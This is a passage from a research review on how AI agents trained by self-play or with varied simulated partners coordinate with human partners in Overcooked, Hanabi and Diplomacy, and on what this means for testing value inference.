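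A programmer could use a rule like this as a simulated user's planner and give the user any goal. The goal would still be known, which is what makes simulation attractive, and the user's mistakes would be based on human data. But this approach assumes that people who want different things make decisions the same way, and the experiment can't test that because everyone in it had the same goal.

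## Games with human partners: agents trained without people

People choose between laboratory gambles alone, but an AI that serves someone has to act alongside that person, who will respond to what it does. Researchers can test this in games by training an agent entirely with artificial partners, then pairing it with a human and measuring their score. The usual training method is *self-play*, in which an agent plays with or against copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players of chess, go and poker, some without any human data. Moving from copies to people is a distribution shift, but it did not hurt these programs' performance.

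### Why self-play works against people but not with them

Chess, go and two-player poker are *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a simple example, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins a dollar if the sides match and loses a dollar if they don't. A player who shows heads at random half the time breaks even on average, whatever the other player does. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that sound self-play methods find a strategy of this kind in any two-player zero-sum game. If the game is balanced, an agent that uses the strategy won't lose on average, however strangely its opponent plays.

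An opponent's mistakes can't push such an agent below its guaranteed result, and they often raise it. In an example from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), an agent takes the branch of a game where a competent opponent would hold it to 3 points, but the human blunders and the agent gets 7. In the paper's cooperative example, the agent heads for a branch that gives both players 8 if the human makes the right move. The human makes the wrong one, and both get 1, the lowest score in the game.

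Suppose an agent can choose a joint action, which earns 10 points if its partner joins in and 0 otherwise, or a safe action, which always earns 5. Two copies of the agent that learn together through self-play will both settle on the joint action and earn 10 every time. With a person who joins 40% of the time, the same agent earns 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, less than the 5 it would get from the safe action. The joint action is better only if the partner joins more than half the time. The agent could not have learned this from more self-play, because its partner there always joined.

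Teams of humans and self-play agents have done well in some games, including the battle game Dota 2. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these agents may have succeeded through individual skill instead of coordination.

### Arbitrary conventions

Coordination can also fail when neither partner makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers must each pull one of ten levers, and score a point if they pull the same one. Two copies of an agent trained together might settle on the fourth lever and score every time, while another pair might settle on the seventh. Both pairs play perfectly, but an agent from one pair will never score with an agent from the other.

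Suppose that one of the levers pays only 0.9. Agents trained by self-play will still choose one of the other nine, because those pay more when both players choose the same one. Strangers should choose the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one that stands out. If they pick at random from the other nine, they will match one time in nine and average 0.11.

Hu and colleagues' method, *other-play*, is designed for *zero-shot coordination*, which means working with a partner never met in training, without practice together. It shuffles the labels of anything interchangeable in the game before each round of training, separately for each player. An agent that always pulls the fourth lever then finds its partner pulling a different one each time, so it learns to prefer the lever that shuffling can't disguise. In symbols, other-play looks for the policy π that maximises

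E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where J is the team's score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling.

People often coordinate through labels that other-play discards. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both go to a famous landmark because each expects the other to think of it. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents trained to avoid specialised conventions fail with partners who use them. Avoiding arbitrary conventions may also leave agents with nothing to coordinate on. When several options are equally good, agents still need a shared signal to choose one, according to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026). Bakhtin and colleagues' clearest example of a convention is language. Agents that invented their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English.

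### Overcooked: a shared kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested how well agents trained by self-play work with human partners in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen and try to serve as many soups as they can in 400 time steps. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for it to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. If both try to step onto the same tile, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024).

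For each of five kitchens, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and split the recordings into two halves. They trained one network to imitate the players in the first half and another to imitate those in the second. The first network served as a training partner. They reserved the second, the *human proxy*, to take the place of a person in testing.

They compared four main kinds of agent:

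- *Self-play agents* learned with copies of themselves.
- *Population agents* learned in groups of three, with altered copies of the best agent replacing the worst.
- *Human-aware agents* learned with the first imitation network as their partner, in most kitchens after a period of self-play.
- *Imitation agents* simply played as the first network did.

Self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the human proxy, where they struggled to match even the imitation agents. Human-aware agents did considerably better. Some of the drop was unavoidable because the proxy played imperfectly. To find out how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the proxy. It scored less than self-play agents did with themselves, but far more than they did with the proxy. The self-play agents could therefore have scored higher with a better model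 of their partner.

Results from an agent that planned its moves instead of learning them suggest that a model of a human partner may need to be very accurate. The agent did well when it had the exact policy of the proxy, the network that stood in for a human partner. When it relied on the first imitation network instead, it often got stuck in loops and scored little or nothing, even though both networks imitated people from the same pool. The loops arose partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from the players to make planning feasible.

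The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. Human-aware agents scored significantly higher overall than self-play agents (p = 0.01) and population agents (p < 0.01). They clearly did better in three kitchens, and in the other two they did about as well as the better alternative.

| Kitchen | What makes it difficult | How human-aware agents did with people |
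|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide | Better than the other agents and than pairs of people |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | Better than both in one starting position, but training went badly in the other |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks must get past each other on a circular path | Better than the other agents and than pairs of people |
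| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone | Weaker, because the imitation network was a poor model of people |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them | Weaker, for the same reason |

The self-play agents' mistakes look like failed conventions. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents had learned to use only one of two pots, and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they usually acted as if everyone would travel in one direction, and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested 25 people in Coordination Ring and found that they used several conventions.

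Human-aware agents had a smaller advantage with real people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, for example by keeping out of an agent's usual path, which the proxy couldn't do. If so, testing with the proxy made the self-play agents look worse than they were, though errors in a proxy can also make an agent look better than it is.

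The comparison with self-play also depends on which games are included. The researchers excluded 41 games, some because the recording was faulty and others because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. They guessed that these people, who knew they were playing with an AI, wanted to see what would make it fail. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), though the advantage over population agents remained. Excluding people who weren't trying to cook was reasonable, but people may react to an AI by testing its limits, and none of the agents' training partners had done that.

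The imitation network behaved less predictably than a self-play partner, so the human-aware agents may have succeeded because they trained on a wider range of situations, not because they learned anything specific to people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because population agents should have gained the same benefit and didn't. However, each population had only three agents, all with the same network design. The researchers accepted that broad enough training might recover most of the loss, and others have since tried training with many different artificial partners.

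Later work suggests that a useful model of people may need only a little human data. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) assumed that people act more like optimal players than random ones. They started with optimal behaviour and adjusted it to human data, which made their models far more data-efficient and helped them generalise to new environments. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) starts from a range of plausible human policies and infers a person's systematic habits during a single game. It predicted people's actions and worked with them as well as imitation learning did, using much less data. Both methods, like Bourgin and colleagues' work with simulated gambles, start with artificial behaviour and use human behaviour to correct it.

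### Hanabi: good scores and unhappy partners

In the card game Hanabi, two players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The team scores a point for each card correctly placed, up to 25, and the game ends after three misplays.

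A hint can mean more than it literally tells the partner. For example, players may agree that a colour hint means "play your newest card". Self-play agents invent many such codes. Hu and colleagues tested how well the codes worked with other agents and then with 20 members of a board game club.

| Agent | Score with itself | Score with separately trained versions | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
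| Basic self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 | not tested |
| Self-play that also learned to predict which cards are playable | 24.0 | 21.0 | 9.2 |
| The same with other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 15.8 |

The basic self-play agents could hardly play with one another. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had reported the same problem in earlier learning agents, which scored barely above zero when researchers mixed agents from separate training runs. Other-play improved play with people as well as with other agents. With human partners, the other-play agent outscored the self-play agent on 15 of 20 shuffled decks and tied on two.

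The second row of the table is more worrying for anyone who hopes to test value inference only on artificial agents. These self-play agents cooperated well with separately trained versions of themselves, but scored less than half as much with people. Agents that share a training method may agree with one another for reasons that don't apply to humans. Hu and colleagues treat success with other agents as necessary for success with people, but their results show that it isn't sufficient.

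Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, asked what people thought of their partners. Each of 29 participants played three games with the other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. Participants didn't know which partner they had. The researchers expected the other-play agent to score higher and be more popular.

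Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better, and thought it the better Hanabi player. The three participants who reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent all expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored a total of 70 points with the other-play agent and only 35 with SmartBot. Another participant, who gave up on the other-play agent after it ignored several hints, said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

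Most of the hostility came from experienced players. The 10 who rated themselves less experienced liked SmartBot and the other-play agent about equally, while the other 19 rated the other-play agent much lower. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. SmartBot uses common human conventions, whereas other-play assumes a partner who has also trained to play with strangers. Human players usually don't prepare that way. They often agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterwards.

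The similar scores don't prove that the two agents were equally good. The sample was small, and the researchers let the decks vary, which makes scores noisy. Both agents also had room to improve. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people on one Hanabi website average 17 points. However, such averages are unreliable because online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

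*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports a larger study in which 241 people rated some agents trained without human data above hand-written ones. These agents had trained with a method that discourages hidden codes by basing play on what the game itself reveals. Team score again predicted preference poorly, and measures such as the variety of an agent's actions predicted it better.

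### Diplomacy: the same method with two players and with seven

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Only one can win outright, and players rarely win without help from others. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support works only if the two orders match exactly. These studies use *no-press* Diplomacy, in which players can't talk and can communicate only through their moves.

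Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play without human data. They first trained it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, which is zero-sum and leaves nobody to cooperate with. Against top human players, it averaged 78% over 26 games after an adjustment for luck. This suggests that the huge number of possible moves was not an obstacle to self-play.

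They then trained another DORA for the seven-player game and tested it against programs that had learned from people. A player's score is a share of the total, so seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, scored 11.0%. Weak play alone can't explain this, because one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. DORA did better against DipNet, an earlier program trained on more than 150,000 human games (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *No Press Diplomacy*). One DORA among six DipNets scored 22.8%.

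Bakhtin and colleagues argue that self-play found a way of playing that works well among DORAs but doesn't fit human habits. Two players may both benefit from attacking a third, for instance, but they must agree on which unit attacks and which supports. The strongest evidence for this comes from a second DORA, which differed from the first only in the random numbers used in training. Each scored between 3% and 8% when it played alone against six copies of the other.

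Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 agent, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but its training penalised departures from human play. Each player in the simulation maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

where π is the player's policy, τ is a network's imitation of human play, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for a player who faces fixed opponents is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

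This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ, except that it starts from human habits instead of random choice. A move that people often make needs less reward to be chosen, and a move that people never make is never chosen. During training, Diplodocus modeled players as having different values of λ, so some stuck closely to human habits while others pursued reward more freely. It then used a low λ for its own moves.

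Four agents entered a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six humans, who knew that one player was a machine but not which. The ranks in the table are adjusted for the strength of opponents and cover the 43 participants, including both humans and agents, who played at least five games.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
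| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for departing from human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against an imitation of human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is fairly convincing, but the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could be chance. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the scores don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best humans. Diplodocus clearly beat BRBot in a separate test against other programs, by 28–29% to 18%. DORA's 13% is close to an average player's share, so learning without people left it mediocre in games with humans. Three expert players also judged the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest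 and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

The order of training also mattered, as did whether self-play was restricted. Another agent first learned to imitate human play and then trained through unrestricted self-play. The longer it trained, the worse it predicted people's moves. In Overcooked, the human-aware agents usually started with self-play and finished with a human model. Using human data only at the start of a simulation is therefore risky, because later practice with artificial agents can undo what the agents learned from it.

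### Why a known goal limits the evidence

In Overcooked and Hanabi, the designers give the agent the scoring rule, and its partner is supposed to want the same score, so the agent doesn't have to infer what its partner wants. An agent that fails with a person therefore has a wrong model of how people behave, not of what they value. In the payoff example, an agent that earns 4 may correctly model the person as preferring 10. Diplomacy players have conflicting goals, but the designers give the agent those too.

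Working well with a person doesn't show that an agent has inferred that person's values. A human-aware agent in a cooking game learns to predict what its partner is likely to do next, and it could learn to predict a machine with no goals in the same way.

When an agent does have to infer what someone values, a wrong model of behaviour can still lead it to the wrong answer. Suppose an observer watches the person who joins in 40% of the time, and assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and expects her partner to join. He will infer that the joint action is worth ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 to her relative to the safe one, or about 4.6 instead of 10. But she may value it at the full 10 and think that her partner will join only 46% of the time. The joint action is then worth 4.6 to her on average, which also gives a 40% chance of joining under the same formula, so the observer has mistaken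 her doubts about her partner for a lower valuation of the prize.

Real players may also want things that the scoring rule leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained to maximise the score still added onions to the player's tomato soup, which made it worthless. The Hanabi players who preferred SmartBot, even though they had scored more with its rival, also cared about something besides points. Researchers can test whether an agent can infer such preferences only if they withhold the goal from it, as they do when they use games to study people's values.

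## Games with human partners: does variety in simulated partners close the gap?

Self-play agents do badly with people because every partner they met in training behaved exactly as they did. An obvious remedy is to vary the partners. An agent that has practised with enough different simulated partners may be able to handle a human as one more variation, as the robot hand's controller did with real physics. Several groups have tried this since Carroll and colleagues' study, mostly in the same cooking game, Overcooked.

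Suppose again that a joint action earns 10 points a round if the partner joins in and 0 otherwise, while a safe action always earns 5. Half of an agent's training partners always join in and half never do. Over a game of 20 rounds, an agent that always plays safe earns 100. An agent that tries the joint action once, and repeats it only if the partner joined in, earns 200 with the joiners and 95 with the others, or 147.5 on average. Varied partners can therefore teach an agent to watch its partner and adapt, which self-play gives it no reason to do. But if a person joins in 40% of the time, the agent has had no practice with a partner like her.

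### Varying the partners or the kitchens

Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind developed the best-known method, Fictitious Co-Play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 agents through self-play, each from a different random starting point so that the agents would settle on different conventions. They saved three versions of each: the untrained network, the partly trained network at half its final score, and the finished agent. A new agent then learned to play with all 96 versions. These partners no longer changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

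Practising with unfinished versions of partners as well as finished ones more than doubled the number of soups that agents delivered with a human proxy, from 4.7 per game to 10.6. Adding partners with different network designs brought no further improvement. Real people stood still for much of each game, and an agent that trains only with finished partners hardly ever sees one do that.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, doubted that any list of separate partners could cover all the ways people play a complicated game. Their method, GAMMA, learns to generate new ones with a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks that train together:

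1. The encoder reads a recorded game and compresses the player's style into a short list of numbers, z.
2. The decoder takes z and the game so far, and predicts the player's next action.
3. To create a new partner, GAMMA draws z at random and lets the decoder play.
4. A new agent learns, by reinforcement learning, to score well on average with these partners.

In symbols, the new agent looks for the policy π that maximises

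E[V(π, μ_z)], with z drawn from p(z)

where μ_z is the partner that the decoder produces from z, and V is the team's expected score. A value of z between those of two known players can produce a partner who mixes their habits, perhaps one who joins in about half the time. The recorded games can come from artificial players or from people. With a small number of human games, GAMMA can also find out which values of z describe people, and draw mostly from those. Without human games, it is only a hypothesis that people fall within the range of partners GAMMA generates, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge.

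Jha and colleagues varied the task instead, in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their agent still plays with copies of itself, but in a huge number of computer-generated kitchens, with the onions, pots and serving points in different places. A habit that depends on one kitchen, such as always walking clockwise, stops being useful. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), they found that varying the kitchens alone prepared an agent well for human partners.

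But varied tasks don't always prevent arbitrary conventions. Zhang and colleagues tested agents in a simple game where two players earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two goals. An agent trained with Jha and colleagues' method did well when the goals were in new places, but when the partner was also new, it earned about half as much as an agent trained with both varied goal locations and varied partners.

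Zhang and colleagues call their combined method Cross-Environment Co-Play. Six agents first learn through self-play across many kitchens, and the researchers save early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then trains with these partners, also across many kitchens. It also has to predict the state of the game one step later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move. Jha and colleagues had earlier combined varied partners with varied kitchens using standard networks, without good results. The prediction task seems to help, since removing it clearly lowered scores when separately trained agents played together.

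### Recent studies with people

The table summarises five studies that tested varied training with human partners.

| Agent | People | Kitchens | Compared with | Advantage in score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play (2021) | 114 | 5 | Self-play, population training, training with an imitation of people | p < 0.001 against each |
| TALENTS (2025) | 119 recruited | 3 | GAMMA, and an agent trained directly on the same partners | p < 0.05 against each |
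| State blocking (2026) | 40 | 5 | Six others, including Fictitious Co-Play, GAMMA and Cross-Environment Cooperation | Highest in every kitchen, p < 0.001 |
| Action disentanglement (2026) | 24 | 5 | One other | 30% to 75%, with no uncertainty given |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play (2026) | 73 | 2 | Five others, including Fictitious Co-Play and Cross-Environment Cooperation | Significant against all five |

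TALENTS, which Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, builds on GAMMA. It sorts the generated partners into a few styles and learns a response to each style. During a game with someone new, it keeps a weight for every style and updates the weights after each action:

updated weight = old weight × (probability the style gave to the action)^η, rescaled so that the weights add up to one

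new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/K

Here η sets how fast the agent learns, K is the number of styles, and α is a small share of the total weight that the agent spreads equally over all the styles. The agent plays its response to whichever style has the most weight. When η is 1, the first step is ordinary Bayesian updating. The second step stops any style from being ruled out permanently, which matters because people change how they play during a game.

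For example, suppose a partner makes ten moves that style A would make 80% of the time and style B 20% of the time, then switches to moves for which these figures are reversed. With η at 1 and no sharing, it takes ten more moves for the two styles to be level again. With α at 0.05, style B takes the lead after three.

Li and colleagues tested TALENTS in a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes and time limits on orders. Each participant played for four minutes with each of three agents, none of which had trained on human data. After the researchers dropped inactive players and people who failed attention checks, about 86 people remained in the comparison of scores and 64 in the comparison of ratings, judging by the degrees of freedom in the tests. Scores differed significantly between agents (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = 0.003), but the choice of agent explains only about 6% of the variation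 within people's scores (partial eta squared).

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) create varied partners by deducting points when a partner comes near a chosen situation, such as standing on a particular tile, so it has to find another way to do the job. The method gradually stops penalizing anything essential, such as using the place where cooks pick up plates. A new agent then plays about half its training games with copies of itself and half with these restricted partners, without being given information about what each one avoids.

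The effect is clearest in a task where four agents must each go to a different one of four goals. They can divide the goals in 24 ways, and independently trained agents tend to pick different ones. Self-play agents earned 990 points with copies of themselves but only 77 with agents from other training runs. Fictitious Co-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957.

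In Kang and colleagues' Overcooked study, each participant played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of five kitchens, without knowing which agent was which. The state-blocking agent did best in every kitchen, but Kang and colleagues had chosen two of its settings separately for each kitchen. They had also trained the Cross-Environment Cooperation agent on kitchens based on the five standard layouts, so the study may not be a fair test of what that method can do with more varied training.

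In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) tried to diversify the agent's responses as well as its partners. One part of their agent chooses among five or six "skills", and another turns the chosen skill into moves. Skills trained this way often end up nearly identical, so they added a reward to make different skills lead to different moves. The reward equals the KL divergence between the agent's behaviour under the chosen skill and its average behaviour. The agent trained with 16 self-play partners of varied style and ability.

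In tests with people, Ahmad and colleagues compared their agent only with HiPT, an earlier agent that also chooses among skills. They report an improvement of 22% to 47%, but the average scores they list give 30% to 75%. They give no margins of error, which could be wide with only 24 participants.

Zhang and colleagues' result is the most impressive, because their agent had never trained in either of the kitchens where it played with people. Four of its rivals had trained in those kitchens, yet it scored significantly higher than all of them. Each person played one short game with each agent in a single kitchen, so there were about 36 people per kitchen. Zhang and colleagues plot the average scores without listing them, so the advantage is hard to quantify.

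### Whether artificial partners predict results with people

Testing on people is slow, so researchers usually test first on artificial partners and human proxies. Strouse, Kang and Zhang and their colleagues each tested agents with artificial partners, proxies and people, and in each study the same agent came first with all three. Strouse and colleagues also found that, below first place, the agent trained on an imitation of human play did better than the self-play agent with both the proxy and people.

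This agreement is encouraging, but the winner was always the researchers' own method. Strouse and colleagues also used the results with artificial partners to decide which agents people would play with, so people would never have played with an agent that suited them but did badly in simulation. Some Hanabi agents did well with separately trained partners but badly with people. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) point out in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* that researchers rarely test directly how well rankings from artificial partners predict rankings with people.

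Even tests with artificial partners don't always rank the methods the same way. In Li and colleagues' tests, GAMMA did better than an agent trained directly on the Fictitious Co-Play partners in three of four kitchens, by 617 points to 427 in the most open one. Kang and colleagues paired each method's agents with others trained by the same method and found the reverse. Fictitious Co-Play outscored GAMMA by 107 to 74 in Counter Circuit and also led in three other kitchens. The two groups used different versions of the game and different test partners, so both results may be correct.

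Ahmad and colleagues' scores show what a human proxy can and can't predict.

| Kitchen | HiPT with the proxy | New agent with the proxy | HiPT with people | New agent with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 | 149 | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 | 124 | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 78 | 97 | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 | 44 | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 | 35 | 20 | 35 |

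Tests with the proxy identified the better agent in every kitchen but predicted both agents' scores poorly. HiPT scored twice as high with people as with the proxy in Asymmetric Advantages, and about 40% lower in Coordination Ring. One likely reason is that a proxy trained on a limited number of recordings can get stuck repeating an action, as Ahmad and colleagues note, whereas a person will usually try something else.

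Fictitious Co-Play had outperformed HiPT in all five kitchens when each was paired with the proxy, but Ahmad and colleagues left it out of the human study to keep the sessions short. The improvement of 30% to 75% is therefore over an agent that was probably not the strongest alternative.

With artificial partners, TALENTS did worse than the simpler agent in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone. This happened whichever set of partners the two agents had trained with. Li and colleagues think TALENTS learned little because it spent too much of its training with partners too unskilled to finish a soup. More variety can therefore make training worse when many of the partners are unskilled.

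### What people thought of the agents

In Hanabi, people strongly preferred an agent that scored no higher than its rival. In most of the Overcooked studies, people liked the agents that scored best. Strouse and colleagues' participants preferred Fictitious Co-Play to every alternative. Zhang and colleagues' participants rated the combined agent as more adaptable and less frustrating than its rivals, and less likely to get in their way. Kang and colleagues' participants found teamwork with the state-blocking agent the smoothest, and they collided with it less often per soup delivered.

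Part of the explanation may be that bad teamwork is immediately obvious in Overcooked. One of Strouse and colleagues' participants complained of partners who "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". An agent that blocks the way in a small kitchen both annoys people and delivers fewer soups, whereas in Hanabi an agent can follow a clever plan that looks senseless to its partner.

People's ratings still add information that scores don't capture. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people preferred the agent trained with an imitation of people to one trained in a population of artificial partners (p = 0.003), although the two did not differ significantly in deliveries. Practice with human-like play may have made the agent a more pleasant partner without making it more productive. People rated TALENTS higher for fluency (p = 0.02) and trust (p = 0.04), but only in comparison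 with the simplest agent. Li and colleagues report no such advantage over GAMMA, although TALENTS outscored it.

### Partners with human reaction times

The partners in these studies differ from one another, but most aren't designed to resemble people. Simmons and colleagues used resource rationality to build partners that learn to play within human physical limits.

The game was Lunar Lander, with one player firing the main engine and the other firing the side thrusters. Each simulated partner reacts after an average delay of 140 to 190 milliseconds, needs a short recovery period after each action, and must hold a button for at least 80 milliseconds. It also fails to notice small changes in speed and tilt. The sizes of these limits come from laboratory studies of people and vary from partner to partner.

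In a pilot, 20 people from the researchers' department and their colleagues played the game alone. They pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, compared with 1.62 for the constrained agents and 6.12 for the unconstrained ones. Simmons and colleagues combined 22 such measures into an overall distance between groups of players. The constrained agents were 4.12 from the people, and the unconstrained agents 7.41. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart, with a 95% interval of 0.57 to 3.03, so even the constrained agents were distinguishable from people.

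The constrained agents were also too similar to one another in some respects. The average time spent holding the main engine varied more than three times as much between people as between constrained agents. On five of the 22 measures, including how often players did nothing, the unconstrained agents were closer to people than the constrained agents were, so giving agents human reaction times evidently isn't enough to give them human habits.

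An agent trained with the constrained partners did about as well as one trained by Fictitious Co-Play when both played with the same unfamiliar artificial partners. It scored 4.0 points higher, with a 95% interval of −1.8 to +10.0. It was also the only agent that scored higher with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with the kind it had trained on. But Simmons and colleagues attribute this partly to the constrained partners being the hardest for every agent to play with.

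All of this is preliminary. Simmons and colleagues have ethical approval for a study in which 100 people will play with four kinds of agent, but they haven't run it yet. The study should show whether simulated partners with human limits are better for training agents, and whether agents rank the same with people as they do with artificial partners.

### Short games in familiar kitchens

The studies with people cover a narrow range of behaviour. Most recruited participants through websites that pay people for online tasks. Games lasted one minute in the studies by Strouse and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues, and even TALENTS had only four minutes with each person. These are good tests of a first meeting, but they show little about whether people and agents would work out better conventions over a week, or whether an agent's habits would become irritating.

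Overcooked may have become too familiar a test. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use it to study coordination with new partners, and in nearly all of them agents are tested in the same kitchens they trained in. They found that agents trained in one kitchen at a time failed in 100 newly generated kitchens, even with artificial partners trained by the same method. An agent that copes with varied people in a kitchen it knows may have learned much more about that kitchen than about people.

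The agents also had advantages they wouldn't have elsewhere. Every player could see the whole kitchen and was supposed to share the goal of making soups. Li and colleagues slowed their agents to human speed, because people managed only three or four actions a second in a game designed for ten.

### Whether human data still adds something

The strongest evidence for variety alone comes from Strouse and colleagues' study. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, used no human data, yet it beat an agent trained with an imitation of people, both in deliveries and in people's preferences. It also did better with the human proxy, although the other agent had trained with a similar proxy. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, an agent called CoMeDi trained with artificial partners that followed deliberately different conventions. It was the only agent to score higher with people than an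 expert human partner did (p = 0.045).

Liang and colleagues compared the two approaches directly and found the opposite. Agents trained on human data did better with real people than agents trained on simulated populations, especially in a new and more complicated kitchen. Generating partners with GAMMA improved results with either kind of data.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Strouse and colleagues compared 96 varied artificial partners with a single imitation of people, trained on half of five recorded games in each kitchen. Their result shows that many different partners are better than one rough copy of a typical human, but it doesn't show that artificial partners are better than equally varied human ones. Liang and colleagues found that a single imitation covers only some of the ways the recorded people played, and that their generated partners covered more. Strouse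 and colleagues suggested combining variety with human-like play.

The newer studies don't settle the question. Li, Zhang and Ahmad and their colleagues compared only agents trained with artificial partners, and Kang and colleagues also aimed to avoid using human data. Their results show that designers can still get a good deal more out of artificial variety, but they don't show how the best of these agents would compare with one trained on many different people.

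More variety isn't automatically better, either. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each method's training partners differed in what they did in the same situation. CoMeDi's partners were the most varied, at 0.43, while the combined agent's scored only 0.30, slightly below Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31. The combined agent still did best with people. It also had the benefit of varied kitchens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partner variety, but it suggests that the kind of variety matters more than the amount.

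On this evidence, variety alone is enough to produce a good partner for a short game with a known goal and a few obvious ways to play. As games become more complicated, the number of possible partners grows far beyond what anyone can simulate, and most of them will be nothing like a person. Human data then helps to find the ones that resemble people. GAMMA's sampling method suggests that a small amount of human data may be enough, as participants in Aiyen's discussion hoped.

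For value inference, partners would also need to have different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* attributes the ruined tomato soup to a lack of this variety. The agent that added the onions had trained by Fictitious Co-Play, with partners that followed different conventions but all made onion soup, because it earned points faster. The paper proposes including partners with other preferences, even when those preferences lower the score. Li and colleagues similarly used 24 partners rewarded for different kinds of action. TALENTS scored 842 in the open kitchen after training with them, compared with 710 after training with Fictitious Co-Play partners, although its test partners were also preference-based.

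A designer can easily add a cook who dislikes onions after seeing a person refuse to use them, but anticipating every such preference is much harder. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward function and doesn't prepare an agent to infer what people prefer in general.

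## Value inference tested on real people

An agent that cooks soup with a person already knows the goal they have both been assigned. To test value inference, researchers have to hide the goal from the system and find a way to check what it infers, even though they can't directly observe what a person really wants.

The usual solution is to assign the goal. An experimenter shows a participant which house to build, hides that goal from the system, and compares the system's inference with it. Similarly, Ghosal and colleagues put points on coloured tiles, and Hong and colleagues told players where to land. The participant still does her own planning, with unprogrammed slips and detours. But because the experimenter chose the goal, the test can't show whether the system would recognise one she had formed herself.

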